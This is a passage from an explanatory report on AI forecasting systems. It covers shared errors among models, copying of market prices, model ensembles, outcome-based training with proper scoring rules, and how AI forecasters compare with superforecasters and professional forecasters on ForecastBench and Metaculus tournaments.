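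Models that always advise buying are always right or wrong together, so the 0.96 mainly reflects their identical advice. Zhang also left out days on which any of the three advised neither buying nor selling, which makes the models look more alike. Across all verdicts, DeepSeek advised selling 27.5% of the time and Claude 1.8%. Still, the models answered separately, and the outcomes could not have leaked to them because the prices had not yet moved. An investor who treated their unanimous advice as strong confirmation would have been mistaken.

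### Copying the market price

Models can also share an error because they read the same crowd forecast. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, includes questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and on one of its leaderboards the prompt contains the current market forecast. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these market forecasts. GPT-4.5 submitted exactly the market forecast on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the market forecast was half a percentage point.

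A high correlation does not prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would also come close to a good price. The 26 exact matches are harder to explain without copying. Bastani and colleagues call copying a shortcut that works but reveals little about the model's own ability.

They add that it isn't even the best shortcut, because the prices in the prompts are typically ten days old when the forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) reports that across 3,175 questions the older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the price on the due date had a score of 0.077.

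Dominus also estimates how much the price helps. ForecastBench runs its own set of models with and without it, and scores them on an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the old price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' own adjustments made the forecasts worse on average.

The post compared entries with the market price on the due date, which was not in the prompts, so its headline finding that 442 of 527 entries scored worse than the price they were given is not quite accurate. A fairer comparison uses the older price that was in the prompts. By that measure, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the price. The human superforecasters also saw the prices, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% was "about right".

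### When to copy a crowd

Copying a crowd's forecast makes sense when the crowd knows more than the model and the model has nothing to add. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, compared forecasts from 15 models without search tools to Manifold prices at each model's knowledge cutoff. The models' Brier scores, where lower is better, were on average about twice the market's, so nearly all of them would have done better by submitting the market price.

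Central bank decisions are another good case, because officials usually signal them in advance. Before the Federal Reserve's meeting in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi's traders gave a 99% chance that the bank would leave interest rates unchanged, and it did. A model that copied this forecast would have had almost no error.

But a model that copies the crowd also copies its mistakes. A model that copied Metaculus on 24 February 2022 would have given Kyiv a 90% chance of falling by 1 April, for a Brier score of 0.81. A model that copied Insight Prediction on the eve of the invasion would have copied a price that one wealthy trader was holding down. Since crowds are usually right, such a model's average score would look excellent, and users could not tell from its record that it had no judgment of its own.

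Copying also creates false confirmation. If ten models copy the same market price, an official who consults all ten sees ten forecasts based on one crowd's judgment, much as analysts of Iraq saw many reports that came from a single informant. If traders then consult the models before betting, their bets partly reinforce the price that the models copied.

Combining a model's independent forecast with the market's can avoid this. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which one agent reconciles the forecasts of several others. On questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market, but the average of the two was more accurate than the market alone. Averaging in a less accurate forecast can improve a more accurate one if their errors differ enough, which can't happen if one forecast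 copies the other.

### The Federal Reserve test

The Financial Times compared an AI forecaster, the market and human superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. It used only AI models whose training ended before each decision. The fullest available account is *Not So Fast* by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result.

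According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market but no better. Its written reasoning for the April 2026 meeting included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it had listed two of these as sources: Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which converts interest rate futures prices into probabilities. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet tell where the market was wrong.

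Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, the superforecasters were certain it would, while the market put the chance in the low 90s and the AI at one point fell below 90%. If the market was at 92% and the AI at 88%, their Brier scores were 0.006 and 0.014, against 0 for the superforecasters. One meeting can't show who had the better judgment, because these differences are tiny and a forecast of 100% would have scored 1 if the Fed had not cut rates.

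A longer record gives stronger evidence that people can improve on the market. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier Financial Times article that found the superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures prices at predicting the Federal Reserve's decisions in 2024 and 2025, though those years included only about 16 scheduled meetings. Good Judgment also points to March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures traders shifted towards the view that rate rises were over. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and the Federal Reserve raised rates again.

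Good Judgment argues that an AI tied to market trackers is structurally unable to resist such a swing. That is true of a system that follows the trackers, but developers can choose whether it does. They could block the market sources, record the system's forecast, then give it the market price and record a second forecast. Comparing the two would show what the system added.

### Mixing different models

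The obvious way to reduce shared errors is to combine different models. Aitchison and colleagues used five forecasts per question and tested all 101 permitted ways of dividing them among five models. The best combination used two forecasts from Mantic's own model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

They then measured how much the score fell when they removed each model and chose the best team from the rest. On their scale, always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, and removing Mantic's model lowered it by 0.6. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, so its value to the team came mainly from how its forecasts differed from the other models'.

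The gains are small, and the researchers picked the best team using the same 113 questions on which they scored it, which favours teams that got lucky on those questions. They calculated no margins of error, and they treat only the ranking as reliable.

Douven tested a larger mixture of 15 models, mainly on 94 Manifold questions that resolved after every model's training had ended. The plain average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Douven then used logistic regression to learn a weight for each model from 160 earlier questions, and the weighted combination scored 0.241.

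The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors differed from the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48) and had almost no relation to accuracy (−0.08). Nine models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven takes this as evidence that the method draws on the variety among the models instead of finding the best ones.

But much of the improvement probably came from caution. Douven found that a formula using only two models, Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.243, almost as well as the full weighted combination. The formula subtracts Haiku's probability from Gemini's and converts the difference into a new probability between 27% and 73%. Staying this close to 50% avoids the heavy penalties that the average received for overconfidence. Even the full combination scored only 0.009 better than always forecasting 50%.

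Caution cannot explain everything. In pairs of events where one happened and the other didn't, the plain average gave the higher probability to the event that happened 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The weighted combination did so 63% of the time. With only 94 questions, this is modest evidence that the mixture contained useful information that averaging lost.

Adding a forecaster to a team helps only if the new member is reasonably accurate as well as different from the others. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against professional forecasters, where 0 means a tie, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

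### Giving each agent different evidence

Developers can also make copies of one model disagree by giving them different documents. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, used three copies of GPT-5.4 mini and up to 20 documents per question. All three agents received the most relevant half, and the researchers divided the rest among them. The agents then wrote forecasts and exchanged their arguments and the documents they cited, but not their probabilities. After a second round, the system averaged their forecasts.

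The table compares this method with a debate in which every agent read all the documents and saw the others' probabilities. The first set has 250 questions from Polymarket, and the second has 231 from the FutureX benchmark.

| Method | Brier score, Polymarket | Brier score, FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everything and shares probabilities | 0.182 | 0.243 |
| Everyone reads everything but shares only arguments | 0.165 | 0.243 |
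| Each agent has some private documents and shares only arguments | 0.165 | 0.221 |
| Always giving the base rate | 0.178 | 0.229 |

In the ordinary debate, the agents' disagreement fell by about three quarters after one round, which Li and colleagues call herding. The debate's forecasts were worse than always predicting the base rate, although nobody would have known that rate in advance.

Li and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to the private documents, but the results differed between the two sets of questions. On the Polymarket questions, hiding the probabilities produced the whole gain, even when every agent read the same documents. On FutureX, hiding them barely helped, and the gain came from the private documents. In either case, hiding the numbers is an easy precaution against cascades, since an agent that sees only an argument has to judge it instead of moving towards a figure.

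A final adjustment pulled the forecasts towards 30%, more strongly for those above that level. This lowered the scores to 0.158 and 0.201. Li and colleagues chose the settings using the Polymarket questions, so the FutureX result is the fairer test, and the improvement there was nearly three times as large. The adjustment corrects the models' tendency to predict too many events, which neither debate nor private documents had removed.

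Copies of one model still share whatever they learned in training, and private documents help only if they contain separate information. For Iraq, three agents with three different newspapers would mostly have read the same officials' claims in different words, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Private documents might have helped more with Kyiv. One agent might have read about Russia's air force, another about each side's troop numbers, and a third about the eight years in which the Donbas front line had barely moved. The third agent would have had a reason to doubt a quick Russian victory before hearing that everyone else expected one.

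## Training on outcomes instead of expert opinion

Combining different models reduces the errors that differ between them, but not a bias they all learned from the same writing. Training on outcomes can remove that bias because the reward depends on what happened, not on what experts predicted.

When the NATO officials Friedman studied said they were 90% certain of a statement, they were right about 60% of the time. A language model that copied their 90% answers would have an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.33 on those statements. A model trained on outcomes would learn to answer 60% instead, which would lower its average score to 0.24. It would not need to know why the officials were overconfident, or to have read anyone who thought they were.

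### Why an honest probability scores best

If the true chance of an event is 0.3, the expected Brier score for a forecast of f simplifies to:

0.21 + (f − 0.3)²

Because the event is uncertain, no forecaster can have an expected Brier score below 0.21. Anything above that is the squared distance between the reported probability and the true one.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
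| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 |

Statisticians call a score proper if honest reporting gives the best expected result. Giving a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one is not proper, because the model loses nothing by overstating its confidence and claiming to be 99% sure. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that such rewards can worsen calibration even as accuracy rises.

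### Turning news into training questions

Developers can observe whether an event happened, but not its true probability, so a model needs many questions to learn from. Because waiting for new events would take too long, they use events that have already happened since the model's knowledge cutoff, and the model forecasts them as if they were still in the future.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues used this method to train OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Alibaba's Qwen3. They collected 248,321 English-language articles from June 2023 to April 2025, three quarters of them from Forbes and the Hindustan Times. A language model wrote three questions about each article, with short answers taken word for word from the text. One sample question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.

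A second language model then threw out questions that the article did not clearly settle, chose the best one from each article and removed hints. Removing the hints mattered because over 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer. Of 744,963 questions, 52,183 (7%) remained. A model trained on unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the hints.

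The surviving questions all resolved after 1 January 2024. Alibaba has not published Qwen3's training cutoff, and the model's answers usually put it at October 2023 or June 2024, so some of the outcomes may have been in its training data. The test questions are safer because they resolved between May and August 2025, after Alibaba released the model in April. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an alternative that trains a model day by day on real events as they resolve, and reports that the model's predictions improved.

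During training, OpenForecaster received up to five excerpts from news published at least a month before the question resolved. It then gave one answer and a probability q that the answer was right. Chandak and colleagues scored it with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

- If the answer is right, the score is 1 − (1 − q)².
- If the answer is wrong, the score is −q².

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states probability q, the expected score is 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, where it is p², so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores only 0.01 on average. Answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero scores 0, almost as much, and a model trained on this score alone did so on about 40% of questions. The researchers therefore added one point for a right answer, which raises the expected reward for the 10% guess to 0.11, while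 the best probability to state is still p. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. This change matters for consensus errors because a model that does not name unlikely outcomes could hardly predict a surprise.

### How outcomes change the model

OpenForecaster's developers trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model answered each question eight times, and GRPO subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then made the reasoning behind above-average answers more likely and the reasoning behind below-average answers less likely.

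An invented example shows how this leads to calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question four times, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and each answer's reward is its negative Brier score. The table gives these rewards relative to the group, and the total for each answer over ten similar questions if three of the events happen.

| Answer | Event does not happen | Event happens | Total over ten questions |
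|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| 0.3 | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.20 |
| 0.7 | −0.28 | +0.32 | −1.00 |

Suppose a model tries forecasts of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 for an event whose true probability is 0.3. Training rewards 0.1 most if the event doesn't happen and 0.7 most if it does. The 0.3 forecast earns the most reward only on average over many similar events, so the model has to treat those events as similar to learn it.

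The usual form of GRPO also divides the rewards by their spread within the group. In this example the spread is wider when the event happens, so the division gives those outcomes less weight, and the probability that earns the most reward falls from 0.30 to about 0.22. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives this distortion mathematically. In its experiments, leaving out the division improved the models' probabilities without significantly changing how often the outcome they rated most likely happened. OpenForecaster's developers also left it out.

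### What the training gained

On the 207 questions that Chandak and colleagues used to make design choices, training raised the model's accuracy from about 36% to 43%. On 302 new questions, the model was right 33% of the time and had a better Brier score than an OpenAI model with 15 times as many parameters. Calibration also improved on tests of science and general knowledge unrelated to forecasting. The size of the gain in logical consistency, such as not giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, is unclear, because the improvement on one measure is 44% in the main text but 15% in the detailed results in the appendix.

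*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer figures for calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The researchers, who work at the company Lightning Rod Labs, trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news.

| Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
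|---|---|---|---|---|
| 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |

Asking the untrained model seven times and taking the median only lowered its Metaculus score to 0.239, so training improved the model in a way that repetition did not. An untrained version with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. But the untrained model was hardly better than always answering 50%, so part of the gain from training may come from reducing its severe overconfidence.

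Ye and colleagues tested what kind of skill the training adds. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, on 1,028 Polymarket events, most with several forecast dates, and let it search a dated news archive. On 230 later events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. They used the version of the score for questions with several possible outcomes, which runs from 0 to 2. They then saved the articles that the untrained and trained models had each found and had both models forecast from each set.

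With the same articles, the trained model scored 0.058 to 0.060 better than the untrained one. Switching to the articles the trained model had found, while keeping the model the same, improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Roughly four fifths of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities, and one fifth from finding better evidence. The trained model was also 0.035 better with no articles. These results support the view that training on outcomes mainly teaches a model how confident to be.

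AI forecasters can get good results without being trained on outcomes. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the most successful systems in forecasting tournaments had combined off-the-shelf models with carefully gathered context.

### Correcting probabilities afterwards

Developers can also use outcomes without retraining the model on each one. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) describes an early example. According to Turtel and colleagues, the system generated several lines of reasoning for each question, used the outcomes to select those whose forecasts had good Brier scores, and trained a model to imitate them.

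The AIA Forecaster, which Bridgewater built in 2025, leaves the underlying model as it is and adds three steps. First, ten agents research the question separately, each choosing its next search based on what it has found. A supervising agent then looks for points where they disagree and runs its own searches to settle them, for instance by looking up a base rate. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor is highly confident in it, and otherwise uses the average of the ten. Finally, a formula moves the result away from 50%.

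Alur and colleagues measured the steps on 498 questions from ForecastBench:

| System | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Without search | 0.123 |
| One run with search | 0.118 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.114 |
| Ten runs and the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with the final adjustment | 0.108 |

They also tried Halawi's way of combining forecasts, in which a model reads them all and writes its own. This method scored 0.117, worse than the plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

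The final adjustment raises the odds to the power √3, or about 1.73. This turns a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) into one of about 92% (11 to 1). Alur and colleagues argue that models' forecasts are too close to 50%, probably because the models were trained on human feedback, and that the formula undoes this. They warn that it helps only when the forecast is already on the right side of 50%.

Applying the same formula to the Metaculus crowd's forecasts on Ukraine in 2022 shows the danger. People, not an AI, made those forecasts, so the example only illustrates how the formula works.

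| Event | Forecast | Adjusted | Happened? | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia invades Ukraine (31 January) | 44% | 40% | Yes | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Russia invades new territory (about 18 February) | 65% | 75% | Yes | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Kyiv falls by 1 April (24 February) | 90% | 98% | No | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The adjustment treats every 90% forecast alike, so it makes a confident consensus error worse. The right direction to adjust forecasts also varies between systems. The debating agents that Li, Tao and colleagues tested did better when a formula pulled their forecasts towards 30%.

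### What the training questions leave out

Most of OpenForecaster's training questions assume that an event will happen. For example, "Who will be confirmed as prime minister?" assumes that someone will be. The consensus errors about Ukraine and Israel concerned whether an attack would happen at all, and questions generated from reported events are rarely about wars that did not break out. Chandak and colleagues found that training only on questions that assume an event did not improve forecasts on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions, so they added 2,000 of those to the training set.

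The questions also look only a short way ahead. Those in the Lightning Rod Labs project covered days to several weeks, whereas Britain's Ten Year Rule looked ten years ahead. Training on a ten-year question requires a model whose cutoff is at least ten years old. A model can also learn only from surprises that came after its cutoff, which for recent models means only a year or two of events.

Training on outcomes still requires someone to determine what happened, and projects that build questions from news rely on the press for this. In late 2002 the press widely reported that Iraq had banned weapons. Questions drawn from those articles could have rewarded a model for giving that claim a high probability, and the correction would have come only after the invasion.

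The rarity of consensus errors is probably the largest obstacle. Suppose experts are 95% sure on each of 1,000 questions and are right on 950. If nothing distinguishes the 50 failures beforehand, a model gets its best score by also giving a probability of 95% every time, so outcome training will teach it to match the experts' forecasts.

Now suppose the experts' evidence was thin on 100 of the questions, and 30 of the failures were among them. A model that could recognise thin evidence would give the experts' answer a 70% chance on those questions and a 98% chance on the rest. Its average Brier score would improve from 0.048 to 0.041. That gives it an incentive to learn when a consensus is weak, but the improvement is less than a tenth of the gain from correcting the NATO officials' general overconfidence. The 50 failures may also not be independent. If 30 of them came from one war, the model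 might learn only about that war, much as Iraq led many people to distrust the warnings about Ukraine.

### Evidence on surprises

Chandak and colleagues' examples suggest that training can lower a model's confidence without improving its answers. One question asked which country would face a new 25% American tariff by 30 July 2025. The answer was India. Before training, the model predicted South Korea with 85% confidence. Partway through, it still predicted South Korea, but with 60% confidence, and later it predicted China with 30%. Its score improved at each stage, although it never got closer to the right answer.

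In two other examples, the trained model switched its answer to the favourite. When asked who would lead the Tour de France after its eighth stage, it correctly switched from Jonas Vingegaard to Tadej Pogačar. When asked who would win the Democratic nomination for mayor of New York, it switched from Zohran Mamdani, who won, to Andrew Cuomo, who had led most of the polls. A few examples can't establish a tendency, but the researchers' review of the model's mistakes also found that it often picked the most prominent name when several were possible.

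Ye and colleagues compared their model's forecasts with the crowd's prices on Polymarket. Before training, the model assigned the actual outcome about half the probability that the crowd did, on a geometric average. Training raised that ratio to about two thirds. Every model in the comparison, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse than the crowd on average across all the questions, but the trained model could still have done better on some that the crowd got badly wrong.

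Many large errors may come from missing facts, which better calibration can't supply. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5 to sort the 100 worst errors in a set of merger forecasts by cause. In 60 cases the forecasting model lacked an important fact or had an outdated one, and in 20 it gave too little weight to a fact it had. In 17 it identified the right risks but chose the wrong probability, and outside shocks explained the other three. Analysts of Iraq and Gaza who relied on public text also lacked important facts. Training a model to search better could help, but search training accounted for the smaller part of the gain that Ye and colleagues measured. No search would have found evidence that governments kept secret.

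*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) provides the most worrying evidence. About 30 models forecast a range of future values for series of numbers that grew faster and faster before the trend broke, including COVID-19 cases, house prices before the 2008 crisis and prices during hyperinflation. The more capable models generally did better over short periods, but they did worse over long ones because they extended the growth too far. When steady growth broke, the more capable models still did better.

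The models had the relevant knowledge. When asked directly about the hyperinflation episodes, they recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. In forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them. It still extrapolated the trend, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

None of this work tested outcome training, and a runaway price series is not an expert consensus. But the Israeli officers who thought Hamas was deterred also made the mistake of assuming that things would go on as before. Merrill and colleagues found that yes-or-no questions scored with the Brier score did not reveal the problem, and on their strategy-game test the more capable models even appeared to do better. Outcome training usually rewards this kind of score, so it would do little to correct the problem.

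## How AI forecasters compare with the best human forecasters

Most contests between AI and human forecasters rank them by average accuracy on short-range questions, the kind of measure that hid the weakness Merrill and colleagues found. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on that measure.

The evidence comes mainly from two organisations. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs the benchmark ForecastBench. Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for forecasting bots, and the Metaculus Cup, in which bots and people compete on one leaderboard.

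### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED's records of political violence. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one round of questions in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute has to correct for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, and a lower result is better. According to Dominus, the superforecasters scored 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market scored 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017.

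The institute then adds back the average difficulty of all the questions and converts the result into an index:

index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A perfect forecaster would score 100. The table gives the overall figures that the economist Tim Harford (2026) reported in October in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, with the corresponding Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Index (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
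|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI forecasters | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models with no special tuning | Just over 61 | About 0.15 |
| Always answering 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, forecasts with several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

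If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%, so the case that they matched the superforecasters is weaker.

Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, though one anonymous entry did too. The lead was small. Dominus gives the system an adjusted score of −0.022 against the superforecasters' −0.017, each with a margin of error of about 0.017.

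### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment replied about a week later, objecting mainly that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline dates from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute had already conceded that its comparison uses a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

There is some evidence that the extrapolation works. The institute tested its difficulty adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. The adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had drawn an unusually favourable mix of market questions, and found that correcting for the mix would improve their score by less than 0.001.

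Comparing index figures from different dates can be misleading. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. The pool of questions had become harder, which lowered everyone's index.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, teams that could discuss questions consistently beat individuals. The baseline is the median of the 39 people's forecasts, so it benefits from combining many opinions but not from discussion. The lack of updating is a weaker objection, at least on market questions, because the AI systems also get only one forecast for each of those.

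The third objection is to the institute's reason for valuing market questions, which is that they often require judgment about unusual events. Good Judgment points out that the institute's examples included whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, questions a forecaster can approach with sports and climate data. Dominus found that half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already considered them nearly settled.

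Some superforecasters raised a fourth problem in a survey that the institute published in February 2026. One participant, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, said that with so many AI entries, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. That explanation fits the market questions well, where two entries out of hundreds ranked ahead of the superforecasters. It is less convincing for the dataset questions, where 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard.

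The institute responded to the complaint about the baseline by promising a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. In October, Harford wrote that the institute was still gathering forecasts. In mid-November, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) still cited the July results in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI had caught up. Good Judgment expects a new round of the same design to solve the problem only briefly, because the new human forecasts will immediately start to go out of date.

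### Professionals against bots

In FutureEval, professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same months, so the human baseline does not become outdated. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus then formed a team of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect which bots were chosen. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

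Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is:

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to the actual outcome ÷ probability the professionals gave to it)

A score of 0 means the bots and the professionals tied. If the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of 60% and the professionals gave it 70%, the bots score −15.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
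|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Roughly −7 to 6 |

Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 93% of the time. The last interval in the table, calculated from that p-value, is wide enough that either side could have been several points better, so the result does not prove that the teams were equal. But the bots were clearly behind in mid-2025, and a year later it was no longer clear which side was better.

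Individual professionals still did better than the bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 991 people in which access to an AI assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate, so some of the professionals' accuracy in live comparisons may also come from AI.

Developers had claimed parity before, on weaker evidence. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two ForecastBench rounds whose questions had already resolved. In May 2026 Metaculus said that it did not trust such backtests because of the risk of leakage, and that professional forecasters had won all its live comparisons by a large margin. Good Judgment repeated that point in July. Metaculus published the much closer spring result in September.

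### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and has about fifty questions a season, such as who would win Nepal's elections. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. By 20 August, a bot called laertes led the Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. In September, the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won a seasonal Cup for the first time.

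A Cup win is weaker evidence than the FutureEval comparison, because luck matters a lot over fifty questions. Midway through the summer, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Another bot from the spring top ten, Preseen-Chestnut, was 40th.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville, the superforecaster who doubted in January 2022 that Russia would invade Ukraine, now works with Preseen. He has come to think that human judgment is often a substitute for analysis that would take a person too long. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's documents.

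That advantage is greatest when the evidence is public and tedious to collect. It would have helped with Ukraine's troop numbers in 2022, but not with the Jericho Wall plan or Curveball's identity.

### Questions about war and diplomacy

The overall scores don't show how well AI forecasters do on war and diplomacy. The July ForecastBench results separate dataset questions from market questions, and questions about conflict can appear in either group. Metaculus lists geopolitics as one of 17 categories in its spring tournament, but its analysis gives no score for that category.

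The spring results by question type offer an indirect clue to how well bots would forecast whether a war will start, which is usually a yes-or-no question. The bots beat the professionals on 21 questions that asked for a number (+3.5) but did worse on 63 yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and nine multiple-choice questions (−5.0). The deficit on yes-or-no questions is small, though, because a score of −2.5 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 98% as much probability as the professionals did, compared with 86% in mid-2025. Metaculus also warns that the samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

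The remaining evidence is mostly opinion. Many people in the institute's survey thought AI did well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and finance, and struggled with geopolitics, where data are sparse. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment told the *New York Times* that machines are "backward looking by definition" in such conditions. He may be right, but people often look backward too. In early 2022, many analysts judged Kyiv's chances by comparing it with Baghdad, which had fallen.

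The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think much of the remaining error comes from chance and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy. If they are right, AI forecasters should stop improving on these questions at about their current level. Astral Codex Ten expects another year or two of results to show whether they are.

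### Why average accuracy says little about consensus errors

Tetlock and Mellers' warning that a good average can hide a disastrous miss applies to AI forecasters too. Suppose an AI forecaster and a human expert each answer 200 questions, and the AI is slightly more accurate on 198 ordinary ones. The other two are about whether a war will start and whether the capital will then fall. The AI puts the chance of war at 10% and the chance of the capital falling at 90%, but the war starts and the capital holds. The human answers 50% both times, yet the AI could still have the better average score across all 200 questions.

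| Questions | AI's Brier score | Human's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 198 ordinary questions (average) | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| Each of the two war questions | 0.810 | 0.250 |
| All 200 (average) | 0.097 | 0.102 |

The AI wins overall, although it was confidently wrong about both the war and the capital. It beats the human by 0.01 on each ordinary question, or 1.98 points in total, and trails by only 1.12 points on the war and capital questions combined. If those two questions each counted twice as much as an ordinary one, the human would win.

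The roles could just as easily be reversed, since the contests provide no evidence that AI forecasters make such errors more often than people do. The human's 50% may not reflect better judgment, because a hedged forecast looks wise after any surprise.

Comparative scores also cancel out errors that everyone makes. If the bots and the professionals had both given Kyiv a 90% chance of falling, the FutureEval formula would have scored the question as a tie. ForecastBench's adjustment has a similar effect. If the market price had also been 90%, the market's Brier score would have been 0.81. Subtracting this from the identical score of a forecaster who agreed with the market leaves 0. A forecaster who correctly agreed with the market on an easy question would also get 0.

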